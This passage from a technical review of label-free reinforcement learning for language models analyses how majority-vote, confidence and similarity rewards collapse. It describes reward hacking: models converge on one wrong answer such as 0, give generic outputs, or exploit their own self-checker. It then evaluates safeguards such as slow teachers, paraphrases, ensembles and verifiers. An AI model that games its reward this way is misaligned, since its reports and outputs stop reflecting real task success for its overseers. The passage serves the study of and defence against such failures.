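They connect this to how quickly a model's training reward stops rising. With gold rewards on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach its maximum reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Llama lacked faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning supports the final answer, as judged by OpenAI's o3 model. Many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't lead to them. Lack of variety does not explain the difference, because Llama's outputs were more varied than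 Qwen's.

To test whether they could change this, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. The model then improved under majority-vote rewards, and improved more if it had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help.

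Another of their experiments suggests that wrong labels alone don't cause the collapse. They replaced the correct answers to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer and kept those labels fixed. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong. But those runs ended after 496 steps, before the point where the vote-trained science model collapsed.

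### How soon models collapse

He and colleagues set out to learn whether better settings could prevent the fall. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority votes, normally with 64 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, and changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 32 rollouts per prompt | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 rollouts per prompt | Collapse within 220 steps |
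| 8 or fewer rollouts per prompt | Stable for one pass (about 270 steps) |
| One prompt per weight update | Collapse within 20 steps |
| All 64 prompts in one weight update | The most stable of the sizes tried |
| KL penalty with coefficient 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later |
| Sampling temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0 | Stable for longer, but with a lower peak |

The model collapsed sooner with more rollouts, even though more rollouts make each vote a better estimate of the model's most probable answer. A steadier pseudo-label rewards the same answer at every step, so agreement builds up faster. With one prompt per update, 20 steps contain 1,280 weight updates, so that result is less dramatic than it looks.

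He et al. combined the most stable settings and kept training, but accuracy still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that the pattern may be a basic limit of such rewards rather than an engineering problem. Results from one model and one dataset can't establish that, but nearly every setting they tried, for votes and for four confidence rewards, ended in decline.

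Other models collapsed at very different times. A base Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a supervised fine-tuned version lasted longer. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, but a version fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 stayed stable throughout the run. Larger models did not always last longer, as the 1.7B Qwen3 model outlasted the 4B one.

He and colleagues count a model as collapsed once its reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose vote reward equals their gold reward, falls below 1%. Reward accuracy can be high even when the majority answer is wrong. If every rollout is wrong and the most common answer has 20% of the votes, the other 80% correctly receive 0, so reward accuracy is 80%. It approaches zero only when nearly all the rollouts agree on a wrong answer to nearly every problem. Sharpening each problem separately could not produce that, since the problems with a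 correct first majority would stay correct. These runs must have lost correct answers that the model originally preferred, as the run that ended in a boxed 1 did.

The time a model takes to collapse under vote rewards can help predict how much it will gain from later training with gold rewards. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more. The test used a deliberately unstable set-up to make the models collapse quickly, after 14 to 195 steps, and needed less than a fifth of the tokens that full training runs would have used. The training needs no answer key, but detecting the collapse does, because reward accuracy compares vote rewards with gold rewards. The claim by He and colleagues that the test needs no answer key is therefore true only of the training.

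The amount of training data mattered more than most settings. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. With 32 problems, the model moved very little from its starting point (a KL divergence of 0.057). A model can memorise an answer to each of 32 problems, and once its sampled answers to each problem all agree, the updates stop. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For nearly every problem, the model's samples settled on one answer, but accuracy stayed high, so the answers must have differed from problem to problem.

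### Correct answers that disappear before accuracy falls

A model can also lose correct answers without any sudden collapse. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while three models trained with TTRL on four mathematics tests. On problems that the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer had often won early votes. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer to these problems won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Lin, Kuai and colleagues use the term "extinction window" for the period in which the correct answer can still win, and report that problems rarely recovered after it closed.

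Their warning signal is the flip rate, the share of recent steps at which a problem's pseudo-label changed, which can be measured without an answer key. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer with 45% probability and the correct answer with 41%. In a vote of 64 rollouts, the correct answer still wins a little over a third of the time, and the pseudo-label changes at nearly half of the steps. If training shifts these probabilities to 55% and 31%, the wrong answer wins 98% of the votes and the label changes at only 3% of steps, even though almost a third of the rollouts are still correct.

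The measurements show the same order of events. While the flip rate was high, 41.1% of Llama's samples on MATH-500 contained the correct answer, but only 3.3% did once the flip rate had collapsed. The model's test accuracy fell visibly only after that.

Lin and colleagues report that 21.6% of problems got worse overall and only 0.7% were newly solved, but these counts are hard to reconcile with their accuracy scores. For Llama on MATH-500, they classify 53.8% of problems as degraded (elsewhere 60.2%), and accuracy on those problems fell by 63 points on average. Average accuracy rose only on the few newly learned problems, so overall accuracy should have fallen by more than 33 points, yet the reported score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Perhaps the score comes from an earlier and better checkpoint. The loss of correct answers may be real, but its size is uncertain.

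Wilson and colleagues found instead that more majority answers changed from wrong to correct than from correct to wrong. They tested on problems outside the training set after 20 training steps, whereas TTRL trains repeatedly on the test problems, so both results could be true.

#### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues use the flip rate to adjust training. Their method, TTRL-Guard, has three parts:

1. While a problem's pseudo-label keeps changing, give the problem less weight.
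2. During the same period, also reward any losing answer that has at least a quarter of the votes.
3. If the label once changed often and has since settled with a large majority, skip some of the updates on that problem.

The paper introduces the weight as a multiplier on the reward, but GRPO's scaling would cancel that multiplier. The final objective also multiplies each problem's loss by the weight, which does have an effect.

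The flip rate doesn't distinguish a contested problem that settles on the correct answer from one that settles on a wrong answer, so the third part slows down both. The second part helps a correct answer only if it is still common. With 64 rollouts, an answer needs 16 votes, so one that has dropped to 3% of the samples gets no help.

The table gives average accuracy over the four tests. SCOPE is the method from *Beyond Majority Voting*, with confidence weights and subgroup votes.

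| Model | Before training | TTRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard beat plain TTRL on all three models. For Llama on MATH-500, it cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%. Two thirds of its lead on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a difference of two to three problems. The same model gained one point on MATH-500, the largest test. Lin and colleagues say that the method works best when the model starts at 30% to 70% accuracy, and that its settings may need retuning for each dataset.

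#### Agreement that rises faster than accuracy

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with rewards based on either votes or correct answers. They tracked the majority's share of the rollouts, which rose much faster with votes. When that share reached its ceiling, at around step 125, accuracy stopped improving. The model trained on votes finished at 22.1% accuracy and the one trained on correct answers at 62.7%.

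Yang, Xia and colleagues call this reward hacking, but a run without reward hacking should also level off once its answers are unanimous, since unanimous groups produce no updates. The accuracy gap also overstates the damage, because the second model trained on the answers to the test questions. The speed at which the answers came to agree is stronger evidence of reward hacking, because gold rewards increase agreement only as far as the model learns to solve the problem, while votes reward any agreement.

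The proposed remedy gives a problem less weight when its rollouts contain very few different answers. Combined with confidence-weighted votes that also draw on earlier steps, it averaged between 53.3% and 53.8% over three tests, compared with 51.6% for TTRL. The penalty doesn't distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one either.

### Similarity and centroid rewards

With a similarity reward, a model doesn't need to repeat one text exactly to gain from this weakness. It can also make its outputs more alike by filling them with phrases that would suit any answer. Suppose each output's embedding has length 1 and combines a generic direction, shared by all outputs, with a direction specific to its content:

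$$e_i = \sqrt{s_i}\, g + \sqrt{1 - s_i}\, v_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the generic share, $g$ and $v_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the content vectors of any two outputs have cosine similarity $c$. If the rest of the group has generic share $t$, an output with share $s$ has an average similarity to them of

$$\sqrt{st} + c\sqrt{(1-s)(1-t)}$$

The share that maximises this satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{c^2} \cdot \frac{t}{1-t}$$

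So whenever the contents differ ($c$ between 0 and 1), the best output is more generic than its group. With $c = 0.5$, the odds quadruple each time the group catches up with the best output, and the generic share rises from 20% to 50%, 80% and then 94%. The reward favors generic output most strongly when the contents differ most, as in open-ended writing, where voting is least useful and a similarity reward is most needed. The calculation shows which way the reward pushes, though real embeddings won't divide so neatly and a model can't adjust its generic share freely.

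Latent-GRPO measures the distance between rollouts' hidden states at the final token, so the easiest way for a model to exploit the reward might be to end every rollout with the same sentence. The final hidden states would probably move closer together even if the answers differed, though they would not become identical, because they also depend on the earlier text. Adding one fixed closing sentence to existing rollouts and measuring the distances again would show how much a model could gain this way.

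Continuous rewards also lack the stopping point that seems to protect models trained with votes on small datasets. A group of outputs that agree almost perfectly still produces updates, which keep pushing the model towards the most typical output.

All of this follows from the formulas, but no study described so far has observed it in training with a similarity or centroid reward. The closest evidence comes from other rewards. The trained model often hacked EMPO's frequency reward when a weak model grouped the answers by meaning, and confidence rewards led to trivial outputs in open-ended writing. He and colleagues also found that the form of the failure depends on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an output made outputs very short, and rewarding low average entropy made them repetitive, while votes did neither. A similarity reward may therefore fail differently from a vote.

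The published runs with these rewards are also short. The vote-trained model that ended up answering with a boxed 1 had sampled about 200,000 rollouts by step 400, around when its accuracy peaked. One pass of Latent-GRPO training uses at most 36,000 rollouts, and one pass of Consensus GRPO's training on summaries uses 80,000. The training on screen positions lasted about 40 steps. Some base models collapsed under votes within 40 steps, so the lack of reported collapses in these runs is some evidence of stability. It is weak evidence because none of the three studies describes a run as long as the most stable vote-trained model took to fail. In a longer run, researchers could track how similar the outputs to different prompts become. If that similarity rises along with the reward, the model is learning phrases or endings that fit any prompt.

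## What limits the exploitation?

Existing safeguards can delay collapse or make it harder to reach, but most don't remove the incentive for it, because a model that gives the same answer to every problem still earns the full reward. The safeguards with the best evidence so far are training on few problems and taking the votes from a slowly changing copy of the model. Distinguishing a wrong consensus from a correct one requires evidence from outside the vote, such as the result of running code.

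### Training on few problems

In the 600-step runs by He and colleagues, only the models trained on 128 or fewer problems stayed stable. Each step used 32 problems, so a model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set (32 problems) and about once in the largest (16,384). He and colleagues repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same result.

He and colleagues attribute the stability to small training sets causing only local changes. As evidence, they cite the KL divergence from the original model, which was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 0.057 is probably an average per token, which would add up to about 28 over an output of 500 tokens. If training raises an answer's probability from 40% to nearly 100%, the divergence over whole outputs must be at least ln(1/0.4), or 0.92.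 They also measured the divergence on the training problems, so it can't show whether the model's behaviour changed elsewhere. The stability may instead arise because the sampled answers to each problem become unanimous sooner when the set is small, and unanimous answers produce no updates.

He et al. compared training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with training on all of DAPO, using 40 problems per step in both runs. On the AMC problems, the vote reward and the gold reward both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. Performance in the DAPO run rose and then fell, as usual. Test questions usually come in small sets, so they are a natural use for this kind of training.

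However, models trained on small test sets still lost correct answers to particular problems, which led Lin, Kuai and colleagues to develop TTRL-Guard.

### Knowing when to stop

Shafayat et al. could stop training before the collapse by tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. He et al. compare models by their Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. A model that collapses later presumably started with more of its confidence in the right answers.

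The measure predicted gains from later training with gold rewards better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. That gap is the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts minus the share solved in a single attempt. The measure also works for multiple-choice questions, where a model can score well on pass@256 just by guessing.

In the deliberately unstable test runs, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These values form two widely separated groups, so a strong correlation could mostly reflect the difference between the groups. The measure is also more useful for choosing a model than for deciding when to stop training it. Faster settings roughly preserve the order in which the models collapse but not the number of steps, and accuracy falls long before 99% of the rewards are wrong.

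Some signs of exploitation can be detected without an answer key. When a model exploits a majority-voting reward, the reward rises sharply and the outputs become short. Another check would be to count how often the same final answer appears across different problems. If the final answer is 0 for half of a batch of unrelated competition problems, the model has almost certainly stopped solving them. This check would miss a model that settles on a different wrong answer to each problem.

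### Votes from reworded questions

Another approach is to take the pseudo-label from somewhere other than the rollouts it will reward. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests two sources: reworded questions and a second copy of the model.

For the first, Qwen3-32B rewrites each problem, changing the wording and setting but keeping the same answer. The policy samples eight rollouts for each version, and the majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other.

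Suppose the original question gets five votes for 42 and two for 40, while the reworded version gets five for 40 and two for 42. Training then pushes answers to the original towards 40 and answers to the reworded version towards 42. Because both updates change the same weights, they should partly cancel. An answer is consistently reinforced only if it wins under both wordings.

This removes errors that depend on the wording, but not a misconception that survives rewording. A model that answers 0 to everything still earns the full reward.

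In the experiments, this version stayed stable when models trained on 7,500 MATH problems but collapsed on about 14,100 DAPO problems. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the DAPO rewordings were too close to the originals. As measured by a model, rewording changed sentence complexity by 9.1% on MATH and 4.2% on DAPO. DAPO's difficulty may matter more, because a model that can't solve a problem in either wording may give the same default answer to both.

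On MATH, the method beat a plain vote on all six models tested, with leads of 0.1 to 2.0 points averaged over four mathematics tests. More than half of that lead may come from having more questions. In a check on two of the models, training on both versions of each question with a plain vote produced 58% and 67% of the lead.

The rewriter doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. For Qwen3-8B-Base, replacing the 32B rewriter with an 8B one lowered the average from 60.3 to 59.5, still above the plain vote's 58.6. A 1.7B rewriter produced usable versions of only 27% of the problems, and the average fell to 56.9.

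#### Scoring free text under other wordings

Exchanging votes requires answers that a program can compare. Kim and Kang (2026), in *CPC-GRPO*, use rewording without that requirement:

1. Write several paraphrases of a prompt.
2. Generate candidate responses from them.
3. Compute how probable the model finds each response under the other paraphrases.
4. Reward responses that have high probability across those paraphrases, leaving out the prompt that produced them.

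In step 3, the model generates no new text and only scores each existing response token by token. Scoring just the beginning of a response can save more computation. Leaving out the original prompt matters because a response will often fit its own prompt best.

Kim and Kang tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. They report strong gains on RobustAlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to the training data. On three other tests, covering science questions, algebra and programming, the method's average score was competitive with or better than those of other label-free methods.

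The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so it is partly a confidence reward. Like similarity rewards, it can also reward vague responses, because a response that suits any prompt will have high probability under every paraphrase. One could test for this by also scoring each response under unrelated prompts. A response that remains probable there is likely generic.

### Votes from a slower copy of the model

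The second source in *Co-rewarding* is a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly than the policy. It starts as the original model. After each step, its weights $\tilde{\theta}$ move a little towards the policy's weights $\theta$:

$$\tilde{\theta} \leftarrow \alpha\, \tilde{\theta} + (1 - \alpha)\, \theta$$

The value of $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher moves 1% of the way toward the student per step at first and only 0.01% at the end. If the teacher updates once per step in a 300-step run, the original model's weights still make up about 82% of the teacher's weighted average after 20 steps and 22% at the end.

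The teacher samples eight rollouts of its own for each problem, and their majority answer becomes the pseudo-label for the policy's rollouts. If the policy suddenly starts answering 0, the teacher does not immediately do the same, so those rollouts receive no reward. The policy would have to keep answering 0 for many steps before the teacher did too.

A third version combines the teacher with reworded questions. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024 after training on DAPO.

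| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.2 | 30.8 | 29.8 |
| Plain majority vote | 57.9 | 46.9 | 35.0 |
| Reworded questions | 57.4 | 51.0 | 36.1 |
| Slow teacher | 61.3 | 58.1 | 39.0 |
| Slow teacher and reworded questions | 61.3 | 58.4 | 38.9 |
| Gold answers | 65.0 | 60.6 | 40.7 |

The slow teacher beat the plain vote on all three models and came within 1.6 to 3.7 points of gold answers. Adding reworded questions made almost no difference. GSM8K accounts for about 7 points of the teacher's 11-point lead on the 4B model, so that lead may reflect reliable formatting more than ability in harder mathematics.

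In other respects, the table understates the benefit of a slow teacher. The 4B model's scores with the plain vote come from before the model collapsed, after which it solved 2.8% of MATH-500. The runs with a slow teacher stayed stable to the end.

However, those runs lasted only 300 to 330 steps, or about three passes through the data, while the most stable vote-trained model in the experiments by He and colleagues took about 1,000 steps to collapse. A slow teacher also eventually drifts towards the policy, and once it has picked up a bad behaviour, it will reward it. Near the end of a run, the rising $\alpha$ nearly stops this drift, but the labels nearly stop improving too.

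### Wrong answers after sound reasoning

A model can seem to have lost its mathematical ability when it has only learned to report the wrong answer. In one output that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues examined, a model trained on plain votes correctly simplified a fraction to 109/33, added the numerator and denominator to get 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer. Rahman and colleagues saw the same behaviour on science questions.

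To see how far the damage extended, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after its collapse under three label-free rewards. Their tests included CRUX, which checks whether a model understands what a program does.

| Reward | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUX | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4 → 2.8 | 26.2 → 24.4 | 53.0 → 52.8 | 51.1 → 50.2 |
| Low entropy | 76.6 → 2.8 | 26.4 → 18.6 | 50.8 → 31.8 | 50.2 → 28.1 |
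| Self-certainty | 68.4 → 2.8 | 25.9 → 14.2 | 50.1 → 8.1 | 48.8 → 29.7 |

All three models failed almost completely on mathematics. The vote-trained model kept nearly all of its other abilities, as measured by tests that don't use a boxed answer. The two models trained on confidence rewards learned to repeat themselves, and they did so on the other tests too.

A program could detect this kind of collapse by comparing the boxed answer with the last result in the reasoning and raising an alarm when they differ. This needs no answer key, but it works best as a monitor, because if it became part of the reward, the model could learn to write 0 in its reasoning too. It also isn't enough for every collapse, since the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained replaced its reasoning with unrelated words.

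### Frozen labels and fresh votes

The slow teacher's success seems to conflict with a result from Wilson and colleagues, who recommend taking votes from the current policy. At step 20 of their run, votes from the original model were almost as accurate as votes from the current policy, but they delivered only 63% of the gold part of the update, compared with 98% for the current policy's votes.

Labels frozen from the original model's votes can penalize later progress. Suppose the original model's vote on a problem was 40, but six of the policy's eight rollouts now reach the correct answer, 42, and two still reach 40. The frozen label gives the two wrong rollouts an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct ones −0.58, whereas a fresh vote would reinforce the correct answer. But if six of the eight rollouts had instead drifted to a default answer of 0, a fresh vote would reinforce that drift,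 while the frozen label would discourage it.

The loss that Wilson and colleagues measured is mostly in the length of the update. Their figures for misdirection, 0.29 with old labels and 0.24 with current ones, correspond to angles of about 25° and 14° from the gold update. A shorter step in roughly the right direction acts much like a lower learning rate, and some optimisers largely compensate for it. Frozen labels may therefore slow training more than they misdirect it, at least early in training.

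Over a longer run, their main cost is that they never improve. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by keeping the teacher fixed at the original model:

| Votes from | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 57.9 | 35.0 |
| Frozen original model | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Slow teacher | 61.3 | 39.0 |

These are averages over the same four tests after training on DAPO. In a similar run with Qwen3-4B-Base, about 25% of the frozen model's labels were correct throughout. The slow teacher's labels became steadily more accurate, while the accuracy of the current policy's labels rose briefly and then fell to almost zero.

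Wilson and colleagues measured how good one update is in a run of 26 steps, before any collapse, while Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested which model is best after about 300 steps, long enough for plain votes to fail. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gold update a slow teacher delivers. At step 20 the teacher's weights are still mostly those of the original model, so it may lose much of the early benefit of fresh votes. A teacher that followed the policy closely at first and slowed down well before the usual time of collapse might avoid this.

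Freezing the labels also does not guarantee stability. It worked for Shafayat and colleagues, but in one test by He and colleagues, a thousand updates on a single round of votes reduced accuracy on three competitions to zero.

### Votes from several models

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, attribute the instability to a model's tendency to treat its own confident answers as correct. They describe this bias with three measures:

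- **Noise rate:** the average difference between the reward a rollout receives and its gold reward.
- **Self-feedback bias:** how closely the rewards match those the policy would have given itself. For a plain vote this is always 1.
- **Symmetry bias:** whether the errors favour over-reward or under-reward. It is the ratio of under-reward to over-reward, minus the ratio that purely random flips would produce.

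Suppose a model answers two problems with eight rollouts each. On the first, six rollouts are correct and win the vote, so every reward is right. On the second, five share a wrong answer, two are correct and one gives a different wrong answer. The vote over-rewards the five and under-rewards the two correct ones, so 7 of the 16 rewards are wrong, a noise rate of 0.44. The ratio of under-reward to over-reward is 2/5, or 0.4, whereas random flips would produce a ratio of 1 because half of all the rollouts are correct. The symmetry bias is therefore −0.6, meaning the errors are skewed towards over-reward.

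Tan and colleagues studied each measure separately by corrupting gold rewards in controlled ways while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on artificial arithmetic problems. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise caused collapse. At the same noise rate, over-reward did more harm than under-reward. Tying rewards more closely to the policy's own answers strengthened both correct and incorrect updates. Under ordinary self-rewarding, noise and over-reward both grew during training.

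Their remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), trains several models together:

1. Sample rollouts from every model and average the models' answer shares.
2. Use the answer with the highest average share as the pseudo-label.
3. Reward each rollout with a mixture of the majority-vote reward and its answer's average share.
4. Select rollouts for training so that likely confident errors count for less and scarce correct answers remain.
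5. Give each model a different part of the questions, with the rollouts from all the models.
6. Merge the trained models into one.

Averaging answer frequencies across models helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each give the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Each model's most common answer is then wrong. If the three wrong answers differ, each averages about 17% across the models, so the correct answer wins with 40%. If all three models give the same wrong answer, it wins with 50% and averaging doesn't help.

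Tan and colleagues report that RLER scored 13.6% higher than the best self-rewarding baseline and 3.6% lower than training with gold answers. These figures cover the whole method, so they don't show how much the ensemble contributed. The mixture in step 3 probably matters little in many groups, because GRPO's scaling cancels its effect when a group contains only two answers.

Shared errors limit this approach, and different models often make the same ones. Training on pooled rollouts could also make the models more alike, reducing the benefit over time. Training compute grows with the number of models, although only one model has to be run after the final merge.

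### Checking answers outside the vote

If every voter makes the same mistake, none of these methods can distinguish a confident wrong majority from a correct one, and updating more cautiously on split votes doesn't help. Checking the answer itself sometimes reveals the mistake.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a check to TTRL. A language model that can run code examines the rollouts, and those that pass count for more in the vote. Suppose five rollouts answer 42, two answer 40 and one answers 36, and only the two that answer 40 pass. If a verified rollout counts twice, 42 still wins by five votes to four, but if it counts three times, 40 wins by six to five.

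The checker improved TTRL even when it couldn't run code, and it helped considerably more when it could. Giving verified rollouts moderate extra weight raised AIME accuracy for all three models tested. The paper concludes that a passed check should act as a preference rather than a final decision. This makes sense because checkers make mistakes, and with unlimited weight, one mistaken pass could overrule every other rollout. Code can also confirm the arithmetic in a solution based on the wrong equation.

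On some tasks, a model may be able to check its own work. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 4 and 6 and a target of 94, finding 25 × 4 − 6 takes some search, but checking it takes one line. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 such puzzles. The model wrote a solution and was then prompted to judge whether it was correct, and that judgment was the reward.

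Both models reached higher accuracy than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy started to exploit its own checker, but they recovered while true accuracy kept rising. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts tried, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

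The reward in this experiment comes from a judge rather than from consensus, and there is no majority-vote run for comparison. The experiment also tests the method under favorable conditions, since few tasks are so much easier to check than to solve. On a long proof, a model that overlooks a gap while writing may overlook it again while checking.

In *CoVerRL* (2026), one model alternates between solving problems and verifying solutions. Majority votes provide rough labels for training the verifier, which then removes suspicious majority answers before they become pseudo-labels. The method beat other label-free methods by 4.7% to 5.9% on mathematics, and its verification accuracy rose from about 55% to over 85%. Because the verifier learns from the votes, it is most likely to catch errors that resemble answers that lost the vote on other problems. It could learn to approve a mistake that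 wins the vote on many problems.

### Similarity and centroid rewards

Some of these safeguards transfer to similarity and centroid rewards more easily than others. The table shows what each would involve. Apart from the use of paraphrases in *CPC-GRPO*, these are suggestions based on how the rewards work, not results.

| Safeguard | Use with similarity or centroid rewards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
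| Few problems | Unchanged | Nearly identical outputs still produce updates |
| Early stopping | Judge a small sample of outputs regularly | Needs people or a reliable judge |
| Reworded prompts | Compare outputs with those for a paraphrase | Generic text suits every paraphrase |
| Slow teacher | Compute the centre from the teacher's outputs | The teacher eventually follows the policy |
| Several models | Embed all their outputs with one embedding model | Models may share habits of wording |
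| Outside checks | Compare a summary with its source, for example | Many qualities of a text have no check |

Robust estimators reduce the influence of a few outliers, so they don't limit the exploitation once the whole group of sampled outputs has moved in the wrong direction.

The slow teacher looks like the most promising of these. In the earlier calculation, each output's embedding combined a generic direction, common to all outputs, with a direction for its content. The best generic share kept rising ahead of the group's, from 50% to 80% to 94%, because the comparison texts came from the policy itself. If they come from a frozen teacher with a generic share of 20%, the best share stays at 50%, so the policy still becomes more generic, but only up to that share.

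For Latent-GRPO, the teacher would also have to process the policy's rollouts and supply the hidden states. Otherwise, the method would compare vectors from two models whose internal representations may have diverged.

Comparing outputs across prompts might remove the incentive itself. The reward would be an output's average similarity to its own group minus its average similarity to outputs for unrelated prompts. In the same simple model, let $s$ be the output's generic share, $t$ the share in all the other outputs and $c$ the similarity of content within the group. If outputs for unrelated prompts have nothing in common except the generic direction, the reward is

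$$\left[\sqrt{st} + c\sqrt{(1-s)(1-t)}\right] - \sqrt{st} = c\sqrt{(1-s)(1-t)}$$

The generic part cancels, so less generic outputs score higher. A model that wrote the same text for every prompt would earn zero instead of the maximum. But this reward could push the model away from features that all good outputs share, such as a clear layout, and it would still favour a mistake shared by all the outputs for one prompt.

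*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewards each token according to the probability a second model assigns to it, so the method works for any text and needs no extracted answer. The policy can't raise this reward just by agreeing with itself, but it can still do so by writing text to which the second model assigns high probability, which may again be generic.
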